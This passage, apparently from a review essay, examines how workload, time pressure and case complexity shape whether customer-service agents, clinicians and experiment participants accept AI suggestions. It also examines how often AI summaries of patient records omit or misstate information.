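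Improving a worker's checking skill can also make results worse at first, because she may start delegating before she checks well enough for delegation to benefit her employer. Results improve again as her skill increases further.

In an extension, Huang and colleagues limit the time available for each task. A tight limit can rule out manual work or thorough checking, which pushes workers towards delegation or lighter checks. Their model assumes that the AI's answer takes almost no time, so accepting it unchecked is always the fastest option. That assumption may be reasonable for a doctor with a long scan to read, but not for an agent who can paste a stock reply in less time than it takes to read the suggestion. Whether time pressure raises or lowers acceptance depends largely on this assumption.

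Huang and colleagues show how employers could estimate the quantities in their model, using records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when shown the AI's output. The AI alone did so in 14. With the AI, the clinician's average time per case was about a third lower. This fits a worker who trades some accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the exercise was not designed to test their model.

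The simple model gives the same result when the AI improves. Suppose checking always catches two-thirds of wrong suggestions, and the share of wrong suggestions in complex cases falls from 30% to 27%. At w = 1, checking now costs 120 + 54 = 174 and accepting unchecked costs 10 + 162 = 172. The agent therefore stops checking, and her error rate rises from 10% to 27%. Her total cost has fallen from 180 to 172, which is a good trade if the 600 assigned to an error covers the harm to everyone, but a bad one if the customer suffers most of the harm and the agent doesn't count it.

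*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) adds mistaken beliefs about how good the AI is. In its model, a worker has limited effort, which she can use to raise each project's chance of success or to take on more projects. If she judges the AI correctly, she puts less effort into each project as the AI improves, and total output rises. If she overrates the AI, she cuts her effort per project too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If she underrates it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly. Even a well-informed worker would check a better assistant less, so less checking is not in itself a sign of failure.

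Mistaken beliefs may also last. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they do not experiment enough. Similarly, an agent who accepts suggestions without checking them learns that one was wrong only if the customer complains and the complaint reaches her.

Qi and Wang describe a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon in which paying people to stay alert also becomes harder as AI improves. The simple model suggests this is because checking prevents fewer errors but takes just as long. If only 3% of suggestions are wrong and checking catches two-thirds of them, it prevents 2 errors per 100 cases and adds 110 seconds to each case. At w = 1, an error would then have to cost the agent 5,500, rather than 600, to make checking worthwhile.

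### Blame, habit and open chats

The figure of 600 treats an error as equally costly to the worker whoever gets the blame. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, makes blame the main influence on the choice. Physicians on an online platform either confirm an AI diagnosis, which takes 5 minutes and is right 90% of the time, or diagnose independently, which takes 10 minutes and is right 95% of the time. Independent work requires more effort, worth 60 in the model's units. An error causes a loss of 2,000, of which the physician bears a share. Physicians work independently if that share is above

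60 ÷ (2,000 × 0.05) = 0.60

If the loss doubles to 4,000, the threshold halves to 0.30. With the original loss, the platform's best policy is to give physicians a share of 0.40, so they confirm the AI's diagnoses.

The physicians in Xiao's model earn a fixed amount per unit of time and don't consider the queue when making their choices. Congestion affects them only through the platform, whose best policy shifts towards fast confirmation as waiting becomes more costly. Taobao's agents earn more when they finish more chats, so a queue gives them a direct reason to hurry. Their choices would also depend on how much of the blame for errors falls on them. If an agent bears only 30% of the cost of an error, her cost falls from 600 to 180, and she accepts the complex suggestion unchecked whenever w is above 0.33, as it is even in quiet hours.

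In both models, blame for an error doesn't depend on how the error came about. A worker might expect less blame for following a wrong suggestion than for overruling a right one, which would lead her to accept more suggestions at every level of workload. A doctor who expects patients or courts to ask why she trusted a machine has an incentive to accept fewer.

Habit could weaken the link between workload and acceptance. In the simple model, the agent compares her options afresh in every case. But comparing takes time, and she may not know whether a case is complex until she has read some of it, so she may prefer a single rule for all cases. If 80% of her cases are simple and 20% complex, the best single rule is to check every suggestion at w = 1 (an average cost of about 66) and to accept every suggestion unchecked at w = 2 (an average cost of 80). She would then accept suggestions in busy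 hours even in simple cases, where her own reply is faster and more accurate. If she instead keeps the rule she learned in a quiet week, her acceptance rate will hardly respond to workload. The Taobao logs are consistent with some such habits, since some agents never used a suggestion and others used one in every chat.

The model also treats cases as if they came one at a time. An agent with several chats open may be able to check a suggestion while another customer is typing, so checking may delay her other work by less than the full 110 extra seconds. But she may have to reread a chat when she returns to it. If checking adds 15 seconds of rereading, the switching point in the complex case falls from 1.09 to 0.96, so she no longer checks even at w = 1. Having more chats open could therefore make her check more or less often, depending on how much of her time would otherwise be idle.

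All of these models, except those in which workers hold mistaken beliefs, assume that workers balance time against errors correctly. Kremer and de Véricourt (2022), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, found in experiments that people make systematic mistakes in this trade-off as unattended diagnostic tasks pile up. A worker may therefore stop checking suggestions much too early or much too late, even if she knows how often the assistant is wrong.

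## Does a heavier workload raise acceptance?

In most laboratory experiments, people under pressure follow AI suggestions more often than people with time to spare. Records from real workplaces show little sign of this, and some show the opposite. Models of how workers decide whether to follow a suggestion allow for both results, because in them pressure pushes workers towards the fastest option, which may or may not be the suggestion. In some experiments, accepting the suggestion is the fastest way to finish, while in others participants have already given an answer and need extra time to change it.

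### A line of waiting customers

The joke experiment that Snyder and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2026 is the closest laboratory counterpart to a customer-service queue. For each simulated customer, participants saw how the customer had rated four jokes on a scale from −10 to 10, then chose which of eight other jokes the customer would like best. Some participants received recommendations from a superior algorithm, some from an inferior one, and some received none. The algorithms used the same four ratings that participants saw. Roughly 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*.

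Participants worked for five rounds of five minutes and served one customer at a time. Under high load, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, or about 37 or 38 per round. A participant who spent 12 seconds on each customer could serve only 25 and earned nothing for the dozen or so still in line when the round ended.

Each customer she served earned her a payment based on the joke's rating and a bonus for speed, which shrank with time spent in line. With five customers waiting, a second's hesitation delayed six people and could reduce the bonus for each. Bartolucci and Vivo's model works the same way, with each minute of checking delaying more people when the queue is longer. But the sums were small, such as 16 cents for a customer who waited 23.5 seconds and rated the joke 6.5.

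Participants saw the algorithm's advice only if they clicked a button, which displayed the recommended joke and selected it. A second click submitted it, while a participant who disagreed had to click on another joke. This layout may have favoured acceptance among those who looked at the advice, but anyone too rushed or sceptical to press the button never saw it. On Taobao, the suggestion appears automatically at the start of the chat.

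*Algorithm Reliance* reports that high load and the superior algorithm each made participants more willing to use the advice. Participants who had both increasingly accepted the advice by default in later rounds, but a higher acceptance rate did not always make the work faster.

Learning as well as pressure could explain why the effect grows. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the research, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) found that participants generally relied very little on algorithms, but that high load increased their reliance and this effect grew over time. They attribute the growth to the extra experience and feedback that come with more customers. A participant who serves 30 customers in a round learns more about the algorithm than one who serves ten. She may then accept its advice because she has seen it work, and might do so just as readily with nobody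 waiting.

The 2022 version also supports this explanation, because teaching participants about the algorithm raised their reliance too, especially when the lesson described its benefits in abstract terms. Snyder and colleagues could separate learning from pressure by comparing participants at the two loads after the same number of customers instead of the same number of minutes. The distinction matters for employers because an experienced agent already knows roughly how good her assistant is, so only the effect of pressure would recur whenever she is busy.

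The joke task also gave participants no good way to check the advice. They could reread the jokes, but they had no record to consult that showed which one a stranger would find funniest. The experiment therefore shows that a queue can make people replace their own judgement with an algorithm's, but not whether it makes them stop opening records that would reveal a mistake.

### A clock on each decision

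Rosbach and colleagues gave pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Being one experience group higher, for example 10–15 years instead of 5–10, was associated with a decrease in reliance of about the same size.

These averages use a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

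|final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5 on both the ordinary measure and the variant. If she instead moves away from the AI, to 30%, the ordinary measure gives −0.5 but the variant gives 0.25. Random changes of mind can therefore look like reliance on the AI, and hurried experts may be more erratic. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that accounts for the direction of each change. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The increase in reliance is therefore probably not just a result of how the variant is calculated.

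Giving more weight to advice under the countdown may also have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates were less accurate then. When they worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 points with it.

Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The number may have stayed the same partly because Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Suppose the true share is 35%, the expert first says 30% and the AI says 10%. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.48, her final estimate is 20.4%, and if she gives it 0.54, her final estimate is 19.2%. Both are below 25%, so the number of errors is the same, although the second error is slightly larger.

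In the experiment's overturned cases, experts were also further from the true value with the countdown, missing it by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Whether the advice comes first

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of time pressure depends on when people see the AI's advice. Participants recruited online played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the best medicine was the one that treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60% of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong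 one in 20%.

Under time pressure, participants saw one timer for the whole session and another that gave them 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned red at zero, but participants could continue. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that matched the participant's answer.

In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without timers. Among those who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, over-reliance rose from 0.41 without timers to 0.59 with them. Among those who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, it rose from 0.36 to 0.44, which Swaroop and colleagues call a marginal increase. A third group received advice before answering on some puzzles, after answering on others and not at all on the rest. In this group, over-reliance was 0.50 without timers and 0.44 with them.

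The timers clearly raised over-reliance in only one of the three arrangements, but that one is the most relevant to customer service because agents usually see a suggestion before they have written anything.

The size of the increase is less certain, because this measure of over-reliance includes mistakes that participants would have made anyway. People without AI assistance had an accuracy of 0.66 without timers and 0.51 with them. Hurried participants are more likely to choose the inferior medicine on their own, and they count as over-reliant if the AI happens to recommend it too. Swaroop and colleagues could estimate how often this happens from the initial choices of the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice.

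In a smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Among those who saw the recommendation first, over-reliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, not a statistically significant difference. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timers were removed. They had apparently learned a quick way to do the puzzles and kept to it.

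If agents form habits in the same way, an agent who learns to accept suggestions at a glance during peak hours may keep doing so in quiet hours. Comparing her busy and quiet chats would then show little difference, even though pressure had changed how she works. The Taobao logs can't rule this out, because most of their evidence on workload comes from comparing chats by the same agent.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that time pressure can also reduce reliance. They separately varied how long participants could look at a problem before giving a first answer and how long they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of time before the first answer depended on the task.

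Cao and colleagues report that participants tended to stick to their first answers, which helps explain the result. Someone who has already answered can finish at once by keeping her answer. To switch, she has to read the suggestion, notice that it differs from hers and decide which is better, and a short deadline leaves no time for that. If she sees the suggestion first, the same deadline leaves no time to work out her own answer.

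In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, participants who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion had 60 seconds for their own answer and another 20 seconds to revise it. Less time for the first answer makes it worse, which gives participants more reason to follow the AI, but less time to revise makes them less likely to switch to its answer. These effects may have partly cancelled out, which would explain why over-reliance rose so little in that group.

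Padmakumar and colleagues call the evidence that time pressure increases reliance robust, citing seven studies published between 1993 and 2025. One of these is the alien experiment, in which the increase was clear only when the advice came first. The list does not include Cao and colleagues' study. Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed, which fits the evidence better. They cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time constraints and another in which people relied on it less.

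### Time pressure with language models

The algorithms in these experiments mostly gave short answers, such as a number or the name of a medicine. A language model produces text or code that people can edit, so pressure can change how they use a suggestion as well as whether they use it.

Padmakumar and colleagues gave software developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application and let them use any AI tools they liked. Developers with one hour used AI in 16% of their work steps, compared with 10% for those with four hours. They also reused the AI's output more or less unchanged more often (in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6%, compared with 22.8%). A language model classified these interactions, and its labels matched human ones about 81% of the time.

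The shorter deadline changed how often workers reused suggestions unedited more than it changed how often they rejected them. An acceptance rate that combines edited and unedited suggestions would therefore leave out much of the deadline's effect.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the experimenters had secretly instructed to be right in some puzzles and wrong in others. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, they consulted it in more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points above the no-assistant level when the AI was right and 15 points below it when the AI was wrong.

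The second experiment added time pressure. An accurate assistant made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one made their answers worse with or without pressure. People can therefore follow wrong advice even when they have plenty of time. If many workers already accept suggestions unchecked when they aren't busy, a heavier workload cannot raise acceptance much further.

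Deadlines and rewards for speed often occur together at work, so it is hard to tell which matters more. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), a trial registered in August 2026, is about both.

### Doing several things at once

Psychologists studied "automation bias" in aviation long before language models existed. This is the tendency to treat automated advice as infallible instead of looking for information oneself. According to Rosbach and colleagues, human-factors research has mainly linked this bias to doing several tasks at once. Researchers have also found it in people doing a single task, so the difficulty of verifying the output may matter too.

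Ni and colleagues found that agents' acceptance of suggestions fell slightly, by 0.6 percentage points per extra open chat, whereas this older research might lead one to expect a rise. One possible reason is that inattention has opposite effects in the two settings. A pilot might be steering and talking to a controller while an automatic monitor checks the engines. If the monitor misses a fault and she is too busy to look at the gauges, she has relied on it by doing nothing. Psychologists call this an omission error, and they call acting on wrong advice a commission error.

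A suggestion to a Taobao agent goes out only if she sends it, so one she is too busy to look at counts as a rejection in the logs. Alibaba's later system, in which an AI agent writes to customers while a human supervises, is more like the cockpit. Its messages go out unless the human intervenes, so the same inattention would count as acceptance.

### What call-centre staff say and how clinicians use drafts

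Customer service staff found redundant or inaccurate AI output a frustrating interruption when they were stressed or had a heavy workload, according to Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025). For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, they interviewed 13 people who answer telephone calls for a power-grid company. The AI assistant these workers use transcribes calls, drafts a summary, fills in forms and labels the caller's mood.

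The staff valued the assistant's transcript, especially when a caller quickly gave an address or an ID number, but most ignored its mood labels because the software tended to mislabel loud callers as angry. One team leader said she sometimes spent so long trimming a draft summary that typing it herself might have been faster. This matches the coupon example, where a worker uses the assistant less in a busy hour because writing her own reply is faster than using the suggestion.

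These interviews come from one site, and Qin and colleagues had no logs to compare them with. Frustrated staff also don't necessarily reject suggestions. Staff had to go through a pop-up window and several steps to correct an address that the assistant had filled in, so a hurried employee might leave a doubtful address unchanged.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) reports how many replies clinicians in two specialties sent to patients and how often they used an AI draft when one was available. The table shows two versions of this rate of use. The first averages the clinicians' individual rates, so each clinician counts equally. The second divides the average number of drafts used by the average number available, so clinicians who had more drafts count more.

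| Group | Replies per clinician | Average of individual rates | Drafts used ÷ drafts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care: pharmacists | 30 | 44% | 29% |
| Primary care: physicians and advanced practice providers | 102 | 15% | 13% |
| Primary care: nurses | 165 | 11% | 5% |
| Gastroenterology: physicians and advanced practice providers | 19 | 24% | 9% |
| Gastroenterology: nurses | 247 | 29% | 24% |

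Draft use did not vary consistently with the number of replies a group sent. In primary care, the groups that sent more replies used drafts less, but in gastroenterology the nurses sent far more replies than the physicians and used drafts slightly more. Nurses, physicians and pharmacists also receive different kinds of messages, and the drafts may suit some kinds better than others.

Comparing the two versions of the rate is more informative. The second is lower in all five groups, which can happen only if clinicians with many drafts tended to use a smaller share of them than colleagues in the same group who had few. The gap between daily and overall rates on Taobao has the same explanation, and here too the pattern may reflect differences between people. A clinician who answers hundreds of messages may write quickly or have a collection of her own standard replies. A better test would compare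 the same clinician's use of drafts on days when her inbox is full and days when it is nearly empty.

Drafts can also add to the workload they are supposed to relieve. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, although 80% received no reply. In a passage that TechTarget quotes, the researchers estimate that reading both the draft and the message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

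Suppose a message takes 20 seconds to read, so reading the draft adds 27 seconds. A clinician with 50 messages would spend about 23 minutes reading all the drafts, including 18 minutes on drafts for the 40 messages she will not answer. When her inbox is full, she may sensibly stop reading drafts, including some that would have saved her time.

Draft quality seems to matter a good deal. In the same health system, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the prompts that generate them improved. By comparison, Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that workload affected whether clinicians accepted computer alerts.

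### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what workers can do instead of accepting the suggestion. Participants in the joke, tumour and alien experiments had to work out each answer from scratch, and pressure made them rely more on advice that was already shown or one click away. Under pressure, Cao and colleagues' participants kept the answer they already had. Customer-service agents and clinicians often have something in between, such as a stock reply or a phrase they have typed many times, so a suggestion may save them little time.

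This explanation fits the results fairly well, but it was proposed after they were known. Swaroop and colleagues varied whether people saw the advice before or after answering, and Cao and colleagues varied the time for the final decision separately from the time for the first look. None of these experiments varied whether people had a quick reply of their own. Researchers could test this by giving stock replies to half of the participants in a queue experiment. If the explanation is right, the queue should raise acceptance less in that half, or even lower it.

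The kind of time pressure also matters. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. A countdown forces a quick decision on the case at hand, but a worker with a large caseload can find time elsewhere by postponing a case, writing shorter replies or working late, so her acceptance rate may change less.

Some agents in Alibaba's survey said they followed suggestions at peak hours. The joke experiment gives this some support, because a line of waiting customers is a large part of what makes an hour busy. But its participants were novices who had no stock replies and were still learning how good the algorithm was, so it is weak evidence about agents with months of experience.

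The table lists the main results by kind of pressure.

| Study | Pressure | Task | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues | Fast arrivals and a visible queue | Recommending jokes, with advice on request | Acceptance rises |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Ten-second countdown | Estimating the share of tumour cells | Weight on AI advice rises from 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Timers | Logic puzzles | Over-reliance rises from 0.41 to 0.59 |
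| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Timers | Logic puzzles | Over-reliance rises marginally, from 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Cao and colleagues | Less time to revise an answer | Decisions with AI suggestions | Reliance usually falls |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | One hour instead of four | Programming with AI tools | Reliance rises, with more unchanged reuse |
| Shaw and Nave | Time pressure | Reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant | People follow wrong advice with or without pressure |
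| Ni and colleagues | More open chats | Customer service by chat | Acceptance falls slightly |
| Qin and colleagues | Busy periods, as staff describe them | Customer service by telephone | Staff report frustration; effect on acceptance unknown |
| *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* | More drafts per clinician | Replying to patients | Lower use among clinicians with more drafts in the same group |

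## Do workers rely on AI more in complex cases than in simple ones?

In laboratory experiments, people rely on AI more for tasks they find hard, at least when they know how well they and the AI perform. There is less evidence from workplaces, and it is mixed. More of Alibaba's agents said they followed suggestions in complex cases than in simple ones, but primary-care clinicians with sicker patients tended to accept fewer computer reminders. These results differ partly because a complex case can bring either one suggestion that saves a lot of reading or many prompts that each require more work.

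### When people know their own accuracy

The clearest evidence comes from three experiments with psychology students in Sydney, published in 2022. Participants worked on easy and hard versions of a task and could use an algorithm, which the researchers told them was right 70% of the time on both. Participants working alone did much better than 70% on easy items but little better than guessing on hard ones, so the best strategy was to follow the algorithm only on hard items.

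In the first experiment, 55 students classified breast X-rays as cancerous or normal, and another 32 judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. The algorithm's answer appeared automatically on some items. It raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points on easy items, which participants got right about 90% of the time without help, but by 13 points on hard X-rays and 4 points on hard dots. Even with its help, participants got only about 60% of the hard items right, so they would have done better by always following it.

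The second and third experiments, with 162 and 65 participants, used only the dots. Participants could see the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting one second. The table shows how often they asked for it.

| Group | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, practice on easy items only | 8% | 30% |
| Second experiment, practice on easy and hard items | 8% | 40% |
| Third experiment, practice on both | 11% | 47% |
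| Third experiment, practice on both and a hint about the best strategy | 17% | 56% |

All participants in the second experiment knew the algorithm's accuracy, but only those who practised on hard items had seen how badly they did on them (53% correct, when guessing gives 50%). This group then asked for help with hard items more often. Showing participants their scores after each later block had no consistent effect, perhaps because some used the scores to track their own improvement. In the third experiment, participants received a hint to use the algorithm for hard items, but the increase from 47% to 56% could be due to chance.

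People need to know their own accuracy to judge whether an algorithm's advice will help them. If an algorithm is right 70% of the time, someone who gets 95% of easy items right would make 25 more errors per 100 by following it, while someone who gets 53% of hard items right would make 17 fewer. But if she believes she gets 75% of the hard items right, she will turn down the help. Few workers receive separate accuracy scores for simple and complex cases. A customer-service agent may know her average customer rating but not how often she misjudges long disputes.

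Participants were also much better at deciding when to ask for a recommendation than at judging it. On easy items, they nearly always agreed with correct recommendations and agreed less often with wrong ones. On hard items, where they used the algorithm most, they hardly distinguished between the two, and every group agreed with at least 83% of the recommendations it asked for, whether they were right or wrong.

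The experiments differ from customer service in two ways. The hard dot tasks, like the tumour images, were uncertain but not complex. The algorithm was also as accurate on hard items as on easy ones, whereas a long dispute may be difficult for an AI assistant too. If the algorithm had been right only half the time on the hard dot tasks, asking for its advice would have been pointless.

### Learning from the AI's mistakes

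AI tools can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, so workers may struggle to learn where the AI is useful. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to such failures. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed in one, three or five attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

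Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A higher bid gave them a better chance of using it, so the bids measure willingness to rely on the AI. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more.

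The number of errors had only a weak effect on the bids. If participants expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, using it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected to fail sometimes. But even if they thought they could write a good description 60% of the time, their bids should have fallen from 27 cents after one error to 15 after five. They may have given more weight to their existing beliefs about AI than to the ten attempts they saw.

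The comparison between simple and complex diagrams averages bids over new diagrams of varying difficulty. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether people learned to use the tool selectively. Anthis and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could check this by comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams within each group.

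### Many reminders for one patient

Ancker and colleagues studied a much older type of software, which uses fixed rules to produce reminders based on a patient's age, sex and diagnoses. A reminder might tell a clinician to offer a flu vaccine or order a cholesterol test, and it usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. The 112 clinicians in the study received 1.27 million reminders between 2010 and mid-2013, and a typical clinician accepted about 19% of those they received.

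Clinicians' acceptance rate was about 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, for example 14% instead of 20%. Clinicians whose patients had more health conditions than the median accepted 18.9% of reminders, compared with 23.5% for other clinicians. After adjustment for the number of reminders and other factors, the link between sicker patients and lower acceptance was just short of statistical significance. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

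Clinicians can accept a smaller share of reminders and still do about as much of what the reminders recommend. Suppose one clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. A colleague who receives four and accepts 14% accepts almost as many, 0.56 per visit. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit, so this example covers the typical range. We would expect this pattern if clinicians had time for roughly one extra task every two visits, however many reminders they received.

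The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats.

These reminders give the clinician something extra to do, whereas a draft reply or a summary does part of the work she has to do anyway. A patient with diabetes, asthma and heart disease can trigger reminders for all three conditions, and the clinician has to work out which matters most. An AI assistant could instead sort through the three conditions and propose one next step. Ancker and colleagues' results show what can happen when complex cases trigger more prompts, but they provide little evidence about whether a clinician would use a good summary more for a complex patient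 than for a simple one.

Their analysis also only compares clinicians with each other, so it cannot show whether the same clinician accepts fewer reminders for her sicker patients. Sicker patients may also more often have good reasons to skip a routine test, in which case a lower acceptance rate would be sensible.

### Reading a long history

An assistant that reads the case history for the worker can help most in complex cases. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a simulated primary-care record, more than 70% of the standard ten-minute appointment in British general practice. A short summary might take half a minute to read. A summary saves more time when the record is longer, but checking it thoroughly also takes longer because the worker has to read the record.

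Omissions from a summary can take more work to catch than false statements. Suppose a customer has written six times about a faulty kettle, and in the fourth chat an agent promised to pay for return postage. If the summary wrongly says that the customer wants a repair, the next agent can open the latest chat and see the request for a refund. If the summary leaves out the promise, everything in it may still be true, so the agent has no reason to look further. To find the promise, the agent would have to read all six chats, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

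If the summary makes eight statements and each takes ten seconds to check through a link, the agent can check them all in 80 seconds. She will find the false ones, but she will notice an omission only if she happens to see the missing information on a linked page.

### How often summaries leave things out

Omissions seem more common than false statements in AI summaries of patient records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego on a summary tool from Epic, which makes patient-record software. In comments on 147 summaries, they reported missing information 46 times and false information five times. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered included this. Another listed the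 narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note listed it as severe.

The tool used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take in so little text that it sometimes summarised only two notes. Current models can read far more. But the physicians could report only the omissions they noticed, so there may have been more. They also rated some summaries positively while criticising them in their comments, so some of the problems would not have shown up in the ratings alone.

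*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, in which 47% of the summaries contained omissions and 42% contained false statements. That study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

Newer models still leave out information that doctors consider important. Lin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise 25 hospital stays. They also trained a program on thousands of summaries written by clinicians to predict which sentences in a patient's notes belong in a summary. The program listed important sentences that Gemini's summary did not cover, and two doctors reviewed the top ten for each stay. On average, at least one doctor judged 5.6 of the ten to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed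 on 2.8. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both doctors agreed on at least one omission.

These numbers could be too low because the doctors reviewed only ten sentences per stay, or too high because they saw only suspected omissions, each with an AI-written explanation of its context. Of the 141 sentences that at least one doctor called an omission, both doctors agreed on only 71. What belongs in a summary is partly a matter of judgement and varies with the reader. Kahl and colleagues point out that emergency doctors and primary-care doctors look for different things in the same record.

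A worker who reads the record herself will also miss things, especially if she has little time. In the research on simulated primary-care records, AI summaries omitted important information less often than clinicians' summaries did, but reviewers rated the clinicians' summaries slightly higher overall (7.39 out of 10 versus 7.00).

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers, who did not know who had written each summary, gave the AI summaries a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5 and the physicians' summaries a 5. The two were about equally correct. Both reviewers trusted 85% of the AI summaries and 96% of the physicians' summaries.

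The Dutch physicians presumably knew the patients they were discharging, while the clinicians with simulated records did not. An agent who takes over a dispute after six earlier contacts is also reading about someone she doesn't know. Without an AI summary, she may read the record hastily and miss just as much as the summary would have left out.

### Do users open the source?

Links from an AI summary to the patient's record make false statements easier to find. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an AI tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Over 11 months, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks, about 40% of them summaries. Yeh and colleagues do not report how often users opened the linked sources, so we cannot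 tell whether they checked the claims.

Some errors are also hard to recognise even for someone looking for them. When clinicians at Duke tested a prompt for discharge summaries, they found that the model occasionally misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Before the prompt went into clinical use, the developers instructed the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses.

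*CARE* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many omissions people find when they set out to review a summary. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, some with automatic flags for likely errors. Without flags, they found 70%, 63% and 20% of the known omissions. With flags, they highlighted only about half of the sentences the software had flagged as omitted. A test of three people on benchmark tasks cannot establish a typical rate, but the results suggest that reviewers differ a lot. Workers who are in a hurry and haven't been told to look for omissions would probably find fewer.

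### How much time summaries save

Duke ran a randomised trial of Scout in late 2025, with 20 participants working on realistic clinical tasks. According to Yeh and colleagues, participants finished about 38% faster with Scout than with the record alone. Their work was more complete, and its accuracy met the trial's standard for being no worse. In a later survey of 100 early users, respondents reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient on chart review, and some said Scout had found information they had missed. These users may have been keener on the tool than most, and the survey did not link their answers to logs.

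Other tools have had less effect. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial in which 17 eye doctors in Kyoto wrote discharge summaries and referrals for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished the summaries about a minute faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance. They took longer on the referrals. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), users of AI summaries in a radiotherapy department gave widely varying estimates of how much time they saved, and the savings did not always come from shorter chart review.

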